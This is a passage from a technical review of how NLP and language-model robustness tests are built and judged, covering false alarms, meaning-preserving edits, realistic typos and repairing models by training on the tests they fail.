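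The tags that contributors assigned by hand give some idea of the quality. Of the transformations tagged for naturalness, contributors marked 18 as always preserving it, 45 as possibly impairing it and 8 as always impairing it. On film reviews, Dhole and colleagues found that the transformations marked as always preserving naturalness lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by an average of 3.3 points, and those marked as always impairing it by 20.5. Some of the largest drops therefore come from text that the contributors considered unnatural.

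Transformations tagged as always preserving meaning lowered accuracy by 9.8 points, compared with 5.5 for those tagged as possibly changing it. Dhole and colleagues suspect inconsistent tagging. Another possible reason is that some edits make the text look strange but keep its meaning. For instance, replacing letters with similar-looking ones lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 94% to 56%, although people can still read the text.

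### Rewrites by language models

Modern language models write much more fluently than a program that swaps synonyms, so grammar is less of a concern. It is harder to tell whether a rewrite keeps every detail that matters, and recent studies have often used another language model to check this.

*AgentRobustBench* (2026) tests AI agents that use software tools. Its audit covered 50 samples of each of four kinds of model-written change: typos and rewordings of user requests, tool descriptions, and descriptions of the values a tool needs. GPT-5.4 rated from 1 to 5 how well each change preserved the intent and information. The scale suits the task because a 3 means that some value or condition has become ambiguous and a 2 means that the correct action may no longer be clear. None of the 46 usable rewordings of value descriptions scored 2 or lower, but with a sample this small, the true rate could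 still be about 6%. One rewrite changed "standard deviation" to "variance measure", which is a different quantity and could lead an agent to enter the wrong number.

For Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues used a stricter definition, under which an edit is acceptable if it leaves the correct answer unchanged and removes no information needed to find it. A language model checked 100 examples for each combination of benchmark and edit. For the four riskiest edits (typos, deleted function words, and merged or split words), three experts also labelled 35 examples per combination. Overall, 99.8% of the cases kept all the crucial information.

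This supports Brittlebench's expected answers much better than TextFlint's ratings support its own. But the criterion doesn't cover whether a person would write such a question. GPT-4o also both wrote the paraphrases and, alongside human annotators, judged them, so it may have missed its own errors. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a model's rewrite may make a question easier by standardising its language. A natural and faithful paraphrase can therefore still be a weak test of how a model handles the varied ways people write.

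Tran used a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, to judge examples from perturber, and it rated every pair as equivalent. This makes a shared blind spot less likely but doesn't rule it out.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) describes a more careful procedure for paraphrases in several languages. Native speakers answered separate yes-or-no questions about meaning and naturalness. They had to answer "no" on meaning if the paraphrase changed a number, name, negation or comparison, or swapped who did what to whom. They had to answer "no" on naturalness if a native reader would notice something odd without knowing that a machine had written the text. If they answered "no" to either question, they had to write a corrected version.

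## How many of the reported failures are real?

A test case can read perfectly well and still have the wrong expected answer. The model then gives a reasonable answer, but the software records a failure. When Cho and colleagues examined the failures LLMorph had reported, they found several causes of such *false alarms*:

- The edit changes too much. LLMorph misspelt the key word in "What is the capital of Chile?" as "apitpul" but still expected the same answer.
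- The edit changes too little. If the relation requires a different answer but the text still means almost the same, a model that keeps its answer is right.
- Several answers are correct. Asked how Charles I and Charles II were related, a model can answer "son" or "successor".
- The software doesn't recognise that two answers match, such as "unknown" and a longer reply with the same meaning.

Even within sentiment analysis, what counts as a failure can depend on whether the model outputs a label or a score. If "superb" replaces "great" in a film review, the correct label is still "positive", but a numerical score could reasonably rise.

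Romanou and colleagues found that word-level edits made models fail nearly all of the programming tasks in HumanEval, because the models copied the errors into their code, as in "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)". A good programmer would correct the names, so this is a real weakness, but it is poor evidence about how well the models understand a mistyped request in English.

### LLMorph's manual check

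Cho and colleagues took three failures at random from each combination of model, task and relation, and three of the researchers divided them up. They compared the original and altered texts and the model's answers, and judged that the model had really gone wrong in 62% of cases. The number of cases was probably 967 out of a possible 972, the figure given twice in the account of the check, although the paper's introduction gives 937. Only one person seems to have judged each case, so borderline decisions may vary.

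Faulty edits were the most common cause of false alarms. Most of the others came from errors in comparing the answers. In natural language inference, the model chooses one of three labels, so the software only has to check whether the labels match, and the researchers found no comparison errors. In question answering and relation extraction, the model writes free text, and LLMorph compares the answers by the similarity of their embeddings. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because the software didn't treat different ways of saying "unknown" as equivalent. In relation extraction, 24% arose because a second answer was also correct.

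The share of reported failures that were real was similar for all three models, so GPT-4's lead over Llama 3 and Hermes 2 probably isn't due to false alarms. The comparison between tasks is less reliable because relation extraction, which had the highest failure rate, was also one of the two tasks most prone to false alarms.

Cho and colleagues recommend three of the relations, which found many failures with few false alarms: inserting a word, capitalising nouns and adjectives to strengthen the sentiment, and swapping two entities that have a one-way relation. Swapping entities produced the 80% failure rate, so more of those failures may be real than one would expect for a task with several valid answers. But the researchers checked at most nine of them, and even if all nine were real, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 28%.

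Cho and colleagues compare their results with 15 earlier studies and conclude that testing LLMs doesn't produce substantially more false alarms than testing older language software. Their own figures make this doubtful, because their average false-alarm rate of 38% equals or exceeds the highest rate reported in 13 of the 15 studies. The comparison is rough, though, because about half of those studies tested translation, and Cho and colleagues applied some relations to tasks they weren't designed for.

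### Correcting the failure rate

LLMorph's overall failure rate was 18%. If 62% of the failures were real, the corrected rate is 0.18 × 0.62, or about 11%. This is only a rough estimate because the sample gave every combination equal weight, while some relations produced far more failures than others. A proper correction would weight each combination by its number of failures:

real failure rate = (sum of Fₖ × tₖ)/N

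Here Fₖ is the number of failures reported for combination k, tₖ is the share of them that are real, and N is the total number of tests. For example, suppose a tester runs 1,000 tests for each of two relations:

| Relation | Reported failures | Share that are real | Real failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 44% | 132 |
| B | 60 | 80% | 48 |

The reported failure rate is 18%. An equal sample from each relation would suggest that 62% of those failures are real, which gives an estimated real failure rate of 11%. The actual rate is 9% (180/2,000). If 80% of A's reported failures and 44% of B's were real, instead of the reverse, the actual rate would be 13%.

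Rerunning the tests doesn't separate real faults from false alarms. In the checked sample, 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms appeared in all ten runs. If a tester kept only the failures that appeared every time, about 60% would be real, slightly less than before filtering. False alarms caused by faulty edits are especially persistent because the altered text is the same on every run, and 46% of them appeared all ten times. False alarms from comparing answers usually disappeared in some runs, when the model worded its answer differently.

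Even a real fault may have nothing to do with the edit, since the models also failed 10% of the tests in which the input didn't change. The correction removes false alarms but doesn't add the errors that the tests missed. In natural language inference, the model's answer to the original text disagreed with the dataset's label in about 29% of tests. Roughly four-fifths of these tests still passed, probably because the model usually made the same mistake on both texts.

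### Two standards for preserving meaning

Brittlebench and perturber are both meant to preserve the meaning of a text, but Romanou and colleagues and Tran checked this against different standards:

| | Brittlebench | perturber |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same correct answer, no crucial information lost | Same meaning |
| Judge | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Material | 2,400 benchmark questions with word-level edits | 313 pairs made from six texts |
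| Accepted | 99.8% | 67% on average |

To check whether the judge was approving everything, Tran included edits that deliberately changed the content. The judge accepted only 15% of these on average.

The materials differ, but the difference in standards probably explains much of the gap. Tran's judge accepted every change to formatting, padding and conventions such as the style of quotation marks. It accepted a much smaller share of the edits that put an emotional appeal before a question or replaced letters with look-alikes. These edits would pass Brittlebench's standard as long as the reader can still make out the question, because the correct answer doesn't change. The closest comparison is with perturber's word-level edits, which also include typos, missing function words, and split or merged words. The judge accepted 74% of them.

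The right standard depends on the task. For a multiple-choice question, only the correct answer has to stay the same. A translation has to reflect almost everything in the text, so the stricter standard suits it better. But that standard would exclude some valid sentiment tests, such as those that swap place names.

The judges can also be wrong. One of Tran's examples changes "What is the capital of France" to a question that begins "Why did the capital of France", and the judge marked the meaning as unchanged. The percentages come from only six source texts, so they demonstrate the method more than they measure each edit's quality.

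Brittlebench's 99.8% should also be read with caution. It comes from using GPT-5 to check the four riskiest word-level edits. GPT-5 found only five faulty cases, such as edits that split the phrase "greater than" or deleted "of" from a description of a quantity. All five came from two benchmarks and two kinds of edit, which together account for at most 400 cases, so the fault rate there was at least 1.25%.

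The human annotators seem to have been stricter than GPT-5. Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and their agreement was 89.2%. Whenever they disagreed, at least one of the three must have seen a problem. On average, they must therefore have flagged at least a third of the remaining 10.8%, or 3.6% of the examples. That is about 17 times GPT-5's rate. (In a separate check of paraphrases, Romanou and colleagues mixed in some deliberately bad examples. If they did so here too, the true figure would be lower.)

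The difference is large enough to affect the conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 78.6% of the original questions correctly. Suppose that an edit makes 3.6% of the questions unanswerable and that the model guesses among four options on these. Its accuracy would then fall by:

0.036 × (78.6 − 25) ≈ 1.9 percentage points

The model lost about 1.9 points when words were merged and about the same when they were split. Faulty questions could in principle account for all of either loss, but for less than half of the 4.3 points it lost to typos. At GPT-5's rate of 0.2%, the effect would be only 0.1 points. The annotators may have been too strict, but a person should check a sample of the failures before a developer treats a loss of one or two points as a weakness in the model.

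### Results that are too uniform

If very different models all fail a test to the same extent, the test itself may be at fault. TextFlint's transformation CrossCategory, which replaces names with names from another category, is a likely example. Gui and colleagues tested ten systems for finding names, ranging from older neural networks to BERT. On the original text their F1 scores were between 88 and 93. These are the lowest and highest scores after each change to the names:

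| Change | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names from another category (CrossCategory) | 41.3 | 47.2 | 5.9 |
| Typos in names | 74.3 | 86.8 | 12.5 |
| Full forms of abbreviations | 51.1 | 79.3 | 28.2 |
| Names outside the model's vocabulary | 43.6 | 73.5 | 29.9 |

On CrossCategory, every system kept between 47% and 52% of its original score, including the commercial services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, even though those services' original scores ranged from 59 to 83. The other changes separated the systems much more clearly.

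To interpret a failure on CrossCategory, a tester needs to know which label the test assigns to the new name. Gui and colleagues' example changes "I love NLP" to "I love Shanghai". If the test kept the old label, a system that correctly identified Shanghai as a place would fail. In TextFlint's source code, CrossCategory is one of three settings of a single class that swaps names. The other two, for full forms and unfamiliar names, leave the category unchanged and so don't need a new label. Because CrossCategory shares their class, it may keep the old label too.

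Keeping the old label would sometimes be right. Gui and colleagues mention difficulty with ambiguous names when they discuss the commercial services. If the replacements are names like "Washington", which can be a person or a place, the rest of the sentence may show that the old label is still correct.

The scores fit either explanation. Suppose that a system still finds all the names it found before, but the expected category is wrong for a share g of them. Then:

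new F1 ≈ (1 − g) × old F1

The scores of all 13 systems fell by about half, as they would if g is about one half. But they would also fall by about half if every system relied on the name and ignored the sentence, and half of the replacement names were misleading. To find out which is true, people would have to label a sample of the altered sentences without seeing the expected answers. Until then, CrossCategory is weak evidence that the systems are faulty, and developers should leave it out of any average.

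In Brittlebench, GPT-5 lost between 3.5 and 5.7 points under ten of the 15 edits, including added personas, paraphrases and spaces around punctuation. The spaces lowered GPT-5's score by 3.7 points, but they lowered Claude Opus 4.5's by only 0.2 and no open model's by more than 1.1 when the prompt had no worked examples. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning may really be sensitive to almost any change, although padding hardly affected it. Or something besides the edits may have differed between the runs. Rerunning the original questions with the same settings would show how much of the loss is due to the edits.

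### Answers that should have changed

A model can also fail by keeping its answer when the task has changed. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tested this with 50 programming problems from LeetCode. They edited each problem up to ten times in one of three ways: deleting words, changing a key word such as "max" to "min", or replacing an ordinary word with obscure jargon. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote programs for the edited problems. The researchers ran these programs on the original problems' tests and took a pass as a sign that the model had solved the original problem instead of the edited one.

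After changes to key words, 46% of the programs still passed the old tests. One reason was that the function the model had to complete kept its descriptive name. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced this name with a neutral one, the share fell to 34%. The second figure is fairer to the models, because if a function's name refers to a maximum but the text asks for a minimum, a reader might reasonably think the text contains a mistake.

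Neither figure is a reliable rate of wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4 made the word changes and was told to alter the problem so that the old solution would no longer pass. The researchers acknowledge that some new problems may still have been compatible with the old tests. Repeated changes could also cancel each other out.

In their main example of jargon, Ismailov and Asanova treat a correct program as a failure to adapt. The original problem asks for the number of segments in a text, where a segment is an unbroken run of "non-space characters". The edits change "characters" to "glyphs", "graphemes" and other technical terms. All the models kept splitting the text at spaces, which is still correct because the number of segments is the same whether they consist of characters or graphemes.

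A program that fails the old tests may solve the new problem, but it may also be broken. The models failed roughly 8–15% of the problems even before the edits. Measuring how often they adapt correctly would require new tests for every edited problem, as Ismailov and Asanova recommend.

The study still shows how a capable model could pass invariance tests without reading carefully. If it recognises a well-known problem and recalls the solution, it can ignore typos, missing words and changed requirements. A tester can detect this by pairing each harmless edit with a similar one that changes the answer. When key words were changed, models trained to reason before answering did not perform significantly differently from ordinary models, and with jargon they returned to the old solution slightly more often.

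### Do the edits resemble real mistakes?

A failure can be real but unimportant if users never write the kind of text that causes it. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) compared artificial misspellings with ones that people actually use. Their software, ANTHRO, collected more than 600,000 word variants, such as "demokRATs" for "democrats", from 18 million sentences written online. It matches words that sound alike and differ by only a few letters.

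They then used ANTHRO and three earlier attack programs to produce variants of offensive words, and searched real comments for them. For news sites, they used more than 3,000 words and 34 million comments. For Reddit, they used five words and counted a variant only if at least 50 people had written it.

| Source of the variants | Found in news comments | Found on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO (human-written variants) | 55.7% | 82.4% |
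| TextBugger (typos and misspellings) | 7.1% | 51.6% |
| VIPER (added accents) | 0.13% | 3.2% |
| DeepWordBug (look-alike characters) | 0.27% | 0% |

Most of the artificial variants therefore don't occur in the news comments. But the percentages count every variant once, however common it is, so they don't measure how often a typical TextBugger typo appears in real text. The results also may not apply to ordinary typing mistakes, because people often disguise offensive words deliberately to get past filters.

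Unrealistic edits can be easy to defend against. VIPER's accents fooled RoBERTa on 99–100% of the comments it had classified correctly, but on only 5–17% after software removed the accents. A developer whose product already removes accents would learn little from the first figure. Realistic edits can be damaging too. ANTHRO's variants fooled RoBERTa 78–93% of the time, and removing accents made almost no difference. As with other attacks, though, these success rates don't estimate how often ordinary comments would fool the model.

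The amount of editing matters as much as the kind. Brittlebench's standard settings give each word a 50% chance of a typo, which is far more than most people would leave in a question. The edit that lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score the most, by 6.5 points, is even less realistic. It has a 10% chance of inserting one to ten spaces after each character, so many words are split. When Romanou and colleagues varied the number of typos for two large open models, accuracy generally fell as the number rose. Lighter, more realistic settings would therefore probably produce smaller losses. A team with access to its users' messages could measure how often users make each kind of mistake and set the software to match.

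### How much depends on the wording of a template?

A failure rate can also depend on how the tester phrases the test. The five sets of templates for Microsoft's offensive-content model gave very different failure rates, but they differed in content as well as wording.

Brittlebench shows the effect of wording alone more clearly, although it uses benchmark questions instead of CheckList-style templates. GPT-4o rewrote each question in three ways: with different vocabulary, with a different sentence structure, and freely. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over six benchmarks. A positive number means the model did better on the rewritten questions.

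| Model | New vocabulary | New structure | Free paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.1 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | −4.8 | −5.7 | −4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +1.9 | +2.4 | +2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with worked examples in the prompt | −3.8 | −4.3 | −3.3 |

Llama 3.1 70B did better on the paraphrases when it saw only the question, but worse when the prompt also contained worked examples. A tester who tried only one set-up could draw the wrong conclusion about whether rewording helps or harms the model's performance.

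The safest approach with a template is to word the same test in several ways and report the failure rate for each. If a model fails 30% of cases with one wording and 5% with another, the difference suggests that the model has trouble with the phrasing and not only with the behaviour under test.

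## Does training on the failures remove them?

A developer who has found a weakness can turn the failed test into training data. This repair loop has four steps:

1. Run the tests and choose one that the model often fails.
2. Generate more examples of the same kind, with their expected answers.
3. Train the model further on these examples, preferably mixed with some of its original training data.
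4. Run the tests again.

Toolkits that generate tests can also generate training examples. TextFlint, for example, can apply the same transformations to training data that it applies to test data.

The failure rate usually falls, but that alone doesn't show that the model has learned the skill. It may have learned to recognise the test's sentences, or it may now give every input the answer that the test rewards. To find out which has happened, the developer also needs the model's accuracy on ordinary data and its results on tests that weren't used in the repair.

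### A training loss for each type of test

Training lowers a model's *loss*, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. A test result is only a pass or a failure, so it doesn't indicate which small adjustment would help. Luz de Araujo and Roth therefore define a loss for each test type that changes gradually with the model's probabilities. They use these losses in BELUGA, their method for studying training on behavioural tests.

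For a minimum functionality test, they use the ordinary loss for classification, called cross-entropy. If p[y] is the probability that the model gives to the correct label y, then:

MFT loss = −log p[y]

The loss is 0.11 when this probability is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1.

For an invariance test, the software picks one altered version of each text at random at every training step. It then compares the model's probabilities for the original, p₀, with those for the altered version, pᵢ, over all labels k:

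INV loss = −(sum of p₀[k] × log pᵢ[k] over all k)

The loss for a directional test depends on the expected direction. Suppose that the model's confidence in its original answer c should not increase. The error ε is the size of any increase:

ε = max(0, pᵢ[c] − p₀[c])

DIR loss = −log(1 − ε)

If the confidence rises from 0.7 to 0.9, ε is 0.2 and the loss is 0.22. If it stays the same or falls, the loss is 0.

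Neither of the last two formulas contains a correct label, so a model that answers "negative" to every text with complete certainty has a loss of 0 on both. The invariance loss is also lower when the model is more certain, even if the edit doesn't change its predictions. With two labels, a model that gives each a probability of 0.5 before and after the edit has a loss of 0.69, while one that gives 0.99 and 0.01 both times has a loss of 0.06. This probably explains why the sentiment model trained only on these two types of test labelled 95% of film-review sentences negative. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that mixing in ordinary training data prevents models from giving nearly every text the same label.

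### TextFlint's repair experiment

Gui and colleagues tried the repair loop on ten models that judge a reviewer's opinion of one item in a restaurant review. They trained the models on reviews altered in three ways: RevTgt reverses the opinion of the target item, RevNon reverses the other opinions, and AddDiff adds contrary opinions about other things. They reported a significant improvement on test reviews altered in each of these ways. On RevTgt, for example, average accuracy rose from 29.99% to 44.97%.

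The results for individual models are less encouraging. Three of the ten now appear to give every review the same label, judging by how their accuracy compares with their *macro-F1*. Macro-F1 is the average of the separate F1 scores for "positive", "negative" and "neutral", so a model that never uses two of the labels scores badly.

Suppose that a model gives every review the same label, and that this label is correct for a share p of them. Its accuracy is p. For the label it uses, precision (the share of its answers that are right) is p and recall (the share of such reviews that it finds) is 1, so F1 is 2p/(1 + p). For the other two labels, F1 is 0. Therefore:

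macro-F1 = 2p/(3(1 + p))

With p at 16.76%, the formula gives 9.57%, and these are exactly BERT-base's accuracy and macro-F1 on RevTgt after training. The table shows both scores, in percent, for the three models whose scores fit the formula throughout.

| Model | RevTgt | RevNon | AddDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 16.76 / 9.57 | 78.52 / 29.32 | 76.26 / 28.84 |
| MemNet | 16.76 / 9.57 | 78.52 / 29.32 | 76.27 / 28.85 |
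| MGAN | 76.26 / 28.84 | 14.09 / 8.23 | 16.76 / 9.57 |

All nine pairs match the formula to two decimal places. The scores also suggest which label each model predicted. Most of the original reviews are positive. AddDiff keeps the correct label and RevTgt reverses it, so a model that always predicts "positive" should do well on AddDiff and badly on RevTgt, as BERT-base and MemNet did. MGAN shows the reverse pattern, which fits a model that always predicts "negative". Gui and colleagues don't publish the models' predictions, so this is inferred from the scores, but it is hard to think of another explanation for all nine matches.

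MGAN's accuracy on RevTgt rose from 14.99% to 76.26%, the largest gain in the experiment. This gain accounts for 6.1 points of the 15-point improvement in the average, although the model had apparently learned only to answer "negative". BERT-base's rise on AddDiff, from 59.03% to 76.26%, is no better evidence of learning.

BERT-base may have collapsed because its input includes the review but not the name of the target. Once the training data contains many reviews with conflicting opinions, this input often doesn't show which opinion to report, so predicting the most common label becomes reasonable. That doesn't explain MemNet's collapse, because MemNet does receive the target. Its training may have gone wrong.

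Three of the printed averages also disagree with the results for the ten models. Recalculated from those results, they are:

| Average over ten models | RevTgt | RevNon | AddDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before → after | 29.99 → 44.97 | 68.23 → 66.18 | 65.13 → 74.15 |
| Macro-F1 before → after | 23.20 → 28.14 | 43.40 → 38.31 | 42.83 → 44.21 |

The paper prints RevNon accuracy after training as 72.96%, which makes a fall of two points look like a rise of nearly five. It also prints macro-F1 on RevTgt before training as 14.96%, which makes the gain look almost three times as large as it was. The individual results may also contain errors. LCF-BERT's four figures for AddDiff match its figures for RevTgt except for one digit, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

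The training did help some models. Excluding the three that always gave the same answer, average accuracy rose from 32.67% to 48.56% on RevTgt, from 68.63% to 70.10% on RevNon, and from 65.71% to 81.75% on AddDiff. BERT+aspect, which receives the name of the target, gained 8 to 16 points on each. But three older models, TD-LSTM, ATAE-LSTM and TNet, gained 26 to 36 points on RevTgt and lost 5 to 15 on RevNon. They may have become more responsive to every opinion in a review, including opinions about things other than the target.

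Gui and colleagues also give no scores on unaltered reviews after the training, so a developer can't tell whether it made the models worse on them. In their shorter ACL 2021 paper, they leave out the experiment and say only that TextFlint supports this kind of training.

### A score that constant answers cannot raise

Xing, Jin and colleagues, who devised the three transformations, had already run a similar experiment with a stricter score. They count a review as correct only if the model gives the right answer for the original and for every altered version. A model that always answers "positive" fails every case that has a RevTgt version, because the original and the reversed review need different answers. Of the 1,120 restaurant cases, 846 have such a version, so this model could score at most 24%.

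All nine of their models scored above that after training on the original reviews plus generated ones, and the average rose from 31.6% to 57.7%. This is much stronger evidence of improvement than TextFlint's. A model must also label the original correctly to get any credit, which limits how far ordinary performance could have fallen.

However, one result suggests that some of the gain came from learning how the program edits text. The researchers included a BERT model that receives the review but not the target. They also trained each model on MAMS, a set of real restaurant reviews in which every sentence contains conflicting opinions about at least two things. The table shows the strict score on the altered restaurant reviews.

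| Model | Trained on original reviews | Trained on MAMS | Trained on original and generated reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-LSTM | 30.2% | 41.6% | 62.8% |
| BERT with the target | 54.8% | 62.8% | 74.8% |
| BERT without the target | 10.9% | 13.0% | 45.8% |

BERT without the target gained 35 points from training on the generated reviews, more than BERT with the target. Without the target, the model had no way to tell which item the question was about, so it can't have learned to separate that item from everything else. It could have learned, for instance, that AddDiff puts its additions at the end of the review and that opinions there don't count. Real reviews with conflicting opinions don't follow that rule, and training on them raised the model's score by only two points.

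Xing, Jin and colleagues say that training on the generated reviews helps more than training on MAMS because the reviews cover more of the possible changes. That may be part of the reason, but the same program wrote both the training and test edits. MAMS therefore gives a smaller but more trustworthy estimate of the improvement, at eight points for BERT with the target.

### Is the data at fault, or the model?

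A repair can also reveal why the model failed. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed giving a trained model a small dose of a difficult test set, then measuring its performance on the rest of that set and on the original test data. They distinguish three outcomes:

- The model catches up on the difficult set and keeps its score on the original data. Its training data probably lacked variety, and the model was able to learn the behaviour all along.
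- Neither score changes much. The model itself is probably at fault, since it can't adapt even after seeing examples.
- The score on the original data falls. The two sets conflict in some way, for example because one label is much more common in the difficult set.

"Inoculation by Fine-Tuning" tested two pre-BERT models for natural language inference on altered sentence pairs from MultiNLI. In one set, the second sentence of each pair ended with "and true is true". In another, it ended with "and false is not true", to catch models that treat any negation as a sign of contradiction. After further training on only 100 examples of either kind, equal to less than 0.03% of its original training data, one of the models, ESIM, recovered over 90% of the accuracy it had lost and kept its score on ordinary pairs. The original failures are poor evidence that ESIM couldn't process negation, because it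 had never seen such endings and quickly learned to disregard them.

By contrast, neither model improved much when trained on spelling errors, and a version of ESIM that also processed words letter by letter did no better. This suggests a weakness in the models, though only for the amounts of training that Liu and colleagues tried.

The third outcome occurred with questions about numbers. ESIM caught up completely after 100 examples but did substantially worse on ordinary questions. A model seems unlikely to learn arithmetic from so few examples, so Liu and colleagues looked for a shortcut in the test. In 35% of the cases, the second sentence contained "more than" or "less than", and the answer to 95% of those was "neutral". Three simple rules of this kind answered over 80% of the set correctly.

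They found a similar problem in reading comprehension. After training on 400 passages that each contained a distracting sentence, the BiDAF model recovered more than 60% of its lost performance, but its score on normal passages fell by 7%. The distracting sentence always came last, so the model could learn to ignore the end of every passage, which is the same kind of shortcut that AddDiff allows.

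*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* also warns that the method is uninformative when nearly all the examples have the same answer, because the model will just learn to give that answer. Many of CheckList's tests are like this. A developer using one for diagnosis should first add similar sentences with the opposite answer.

The later study *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) had less success with this kind of repair. It used 100 to 300 altered examples to fine-tune a RoBERTa model that judges statements about tables. The model improved on statements whose correct answer had changed and on tables with altered facts, but did worse on the original test sets in both cases.

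### Repairs with ten examples

Retraining a model on all its data takes hours, so Malon, Li and Kruus (2022), in *Fast Few-shot Debugging for NLU Test Suites*, looked for a quicker repair. They chose 13 tests from CheckList and from HANS, a suite for natural language inference, on which BERT did badly. Their method uses ten examples from a test and works as follows:

1. Train the model on the ten examples until it gets them all right, which takes at most three passes.
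2. Search the original training data for 20 examples that the model used to get right and now gets wrong.
3. Go back to the model as it was before the repair, and train it on all 30 examples together.

The second step finds the knowledge that the repair is most likely to damage. Each cell in the table gives percent accuracy on the rest of the test, then on the original task. "Full retraining" means training again on all the original data, with the ten examples repeated to make up half of the training data.

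| Test | Before | Ten examples only | Ten plus 20 damaged examples | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words between the negation and the praise | 44.8 / 92.5 | 100 / 91.7 | 100 / 91.3 | 100 / 92.1 |
| Writer's opinion has changed over time | 79.3 / 92.5 | 86.0 / 91.4 | 87.7 / 91.9 | 73.5 / 93.1 |
| Writer disagrees with other people | 61.6 / 92.5 | 60.2 / 91.5 | 77.7 / 88.5 | 51.2 / 92.8 |
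| Clauses after "if" (HANS) | 0 / 83.8 | 100 / 81.3 | 100 / 84.1 | 92.0 / 83.6 |

On the test with "if", the method took 25 seconds, while full retraining would have taken about seven hours. It preserved the original accuracy better than the other quick methods on 11 of the 13 tests. Another method, which penalises any change in the model's predictions on ordinary examples, repaired the tested behaviour more often but usually reduced accuracy on the original task more.

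Training BERT on ten examples in which a writer's opinion differs from other people's made it slightly worse at new cases of the same kind, and full retraining made it ten points worse. Adding the 20 damaged examples helped, but lowered its score on ordinary film reviews by four points. A developer therefore can't assume that training on the failures from a test will improve the model even on that test.

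The perfect scores are also less impressive than they look, because the ten training examples come from the same templates as the test cases. In the first row, the expected answer is always "negative", so BERT could score 100% by learning that sentences with this structure are negative, without working out what the negation applies to. Malon and colleagues themselves call for suites that don't rely on templates, because template-based behaviours are too easy to learn.

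### Repairs that cause new faults

*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022), which introduces AdaTest, argues that one round of repair is rarely enough because the first fix often introduces a new fault. It describes a RoBERTa sentiment model that classified neutral statements about immigration as negative, such as "I am an undocumented new hire". After training on corrected examples, the model often classified any statement about immigration as neutral, including "I oppose the Muslim ban". Training it on more correctly labelled examples of both kinds of statement fixed this.

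AdaTest makes it practical to look for such side effects after every fix. It shows GPT-3 several existing tests and asks for more like them. The software runs the suggestions on the model under test and lists the most likely failures first. The user discards invalid suggestions, and the rest become examples for the next round. When the user has found enough failures, the software trains the model on an equal mixture of these tests and its original training data. The search then starts again on the repaired model.

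Checking whether training removed the failures depends on being able to create new tests quickly, because a test used for training no longer provides independent evidence. In one study, ten machine-learning experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList.

Ribeiro and Lundberg compared CheckList and AdaTest as sources of training data, using RoBERTa models for duplicate-question detection and sentiment analysis. For each of six weak tests per task, they took either 50 examples from CheckList's templates or about 40 to 55 that a user had collected over three or four rounds of AdaTest. They then checked every test in the CheckList suite for statistically significant changes in failure rate. They counted a test as fixed if its rate fell from above 20% to below 20%, and as broken if it rose from below 20% to above.

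The original duplicate-question model failed 22 of 53 tests. Training on the AdaTest examples for all six chosen tests fixed 11 and broke none. Training on CheckList's examples often broke other tests, as did training on examples from only the first round of AdaTest. The first-round result suggests that the repeated search matters as well as the greater variety of sentences. The count could miss some damage, since a test whose failure rate rose from 1% to 19% would not count as broken. However, lowering the threshold to 10% did not change the overall comparison.

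The researchers also measured accuracy on ordinary validation data and on a harder dataset for each task. The harder datasets were PAWS, which contains pairs of questions that share most of their words but often differ in meaning, and DynaSent, which contains sentences that are hard for sentiment models to classify.

| Data | Before | After CheckList examples | After AdaTest examples |
|---|---|---|---|
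| Duplicate questions, validation | 91.9% | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| PAWS | 44.4% | 32.9% | 53.8% |
| Sentiment, validation | 76.8% | 76.3% | 75.8% |
| DynaSent | 62.0% | 63.0% | 67.0% |

The two repairs had similar validation scores, but the one that used CheckList's examples seriously hurt the model's performance on PAWS. One of the six tests shows how this can happen. It pairs questions that have the same meaning, such as "How do I become more patient?" and "How do I become less irritable?" After training on such pairs, the model also treated "more British" and "less American" as equivalent. It had learned to label two questions as duplicates when one contained "more" and the other "less", whatever the adjectives. No test in the suite covered this exact mistake, so rerunning the suite would not have shown it directly.

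A team at a large software company met the same problem when it used AdaTest on a model that finds tasks in emails and meeting notes. The model had missed passive sentences such as "the experiment will be run next week". After the team fixed that, the model also marked "the event will be attended by the dean" as a task, and the team had to correct this in the next round. After about three hours of this work by one team member, the model's F1 had risen from 51.4 to 77.3 on one new dataset and from 54.4 to 76.5 on another. The team's earlier attempt, which added training examples written by GPT-3, had reached about 66 on both. The comparison is fairly convincing because the datasets came from sources the team hadn't used for training, although the tool's developers reported it and only one person did the repairs.

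### Training language models on altered instructions

Most of these experiments repaired models that choose from a fixed set of labels. With an LLM, a developer can also alter the instruction. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) trained models of several sizes on instructions with deliberately damaged structure. Models trained on heavily altered instructions tended to do better on both altered and normal prompts. The paper suggests that the damage encourages a model to form a more flexible idea of the task. If so, the training avoids the usual trade-off with ordinary performance. But a model can also do better because it relies less on the instruction and more on the format of the question, which would hurt it when the instruction contains an unusual requirement.

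However, retraining may not be the best remedy for typos. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) compared several defences for Llama 3 and Flan-T5 on three language tasks, including SST-2 film reviews. The researchers changed letters and words in the instructions but not in the texts. *Self-denoising*, in which a language model first cleans up the damaged instruction, worked best on average. It raised performance considerably more than supervised training or combining several answers did.

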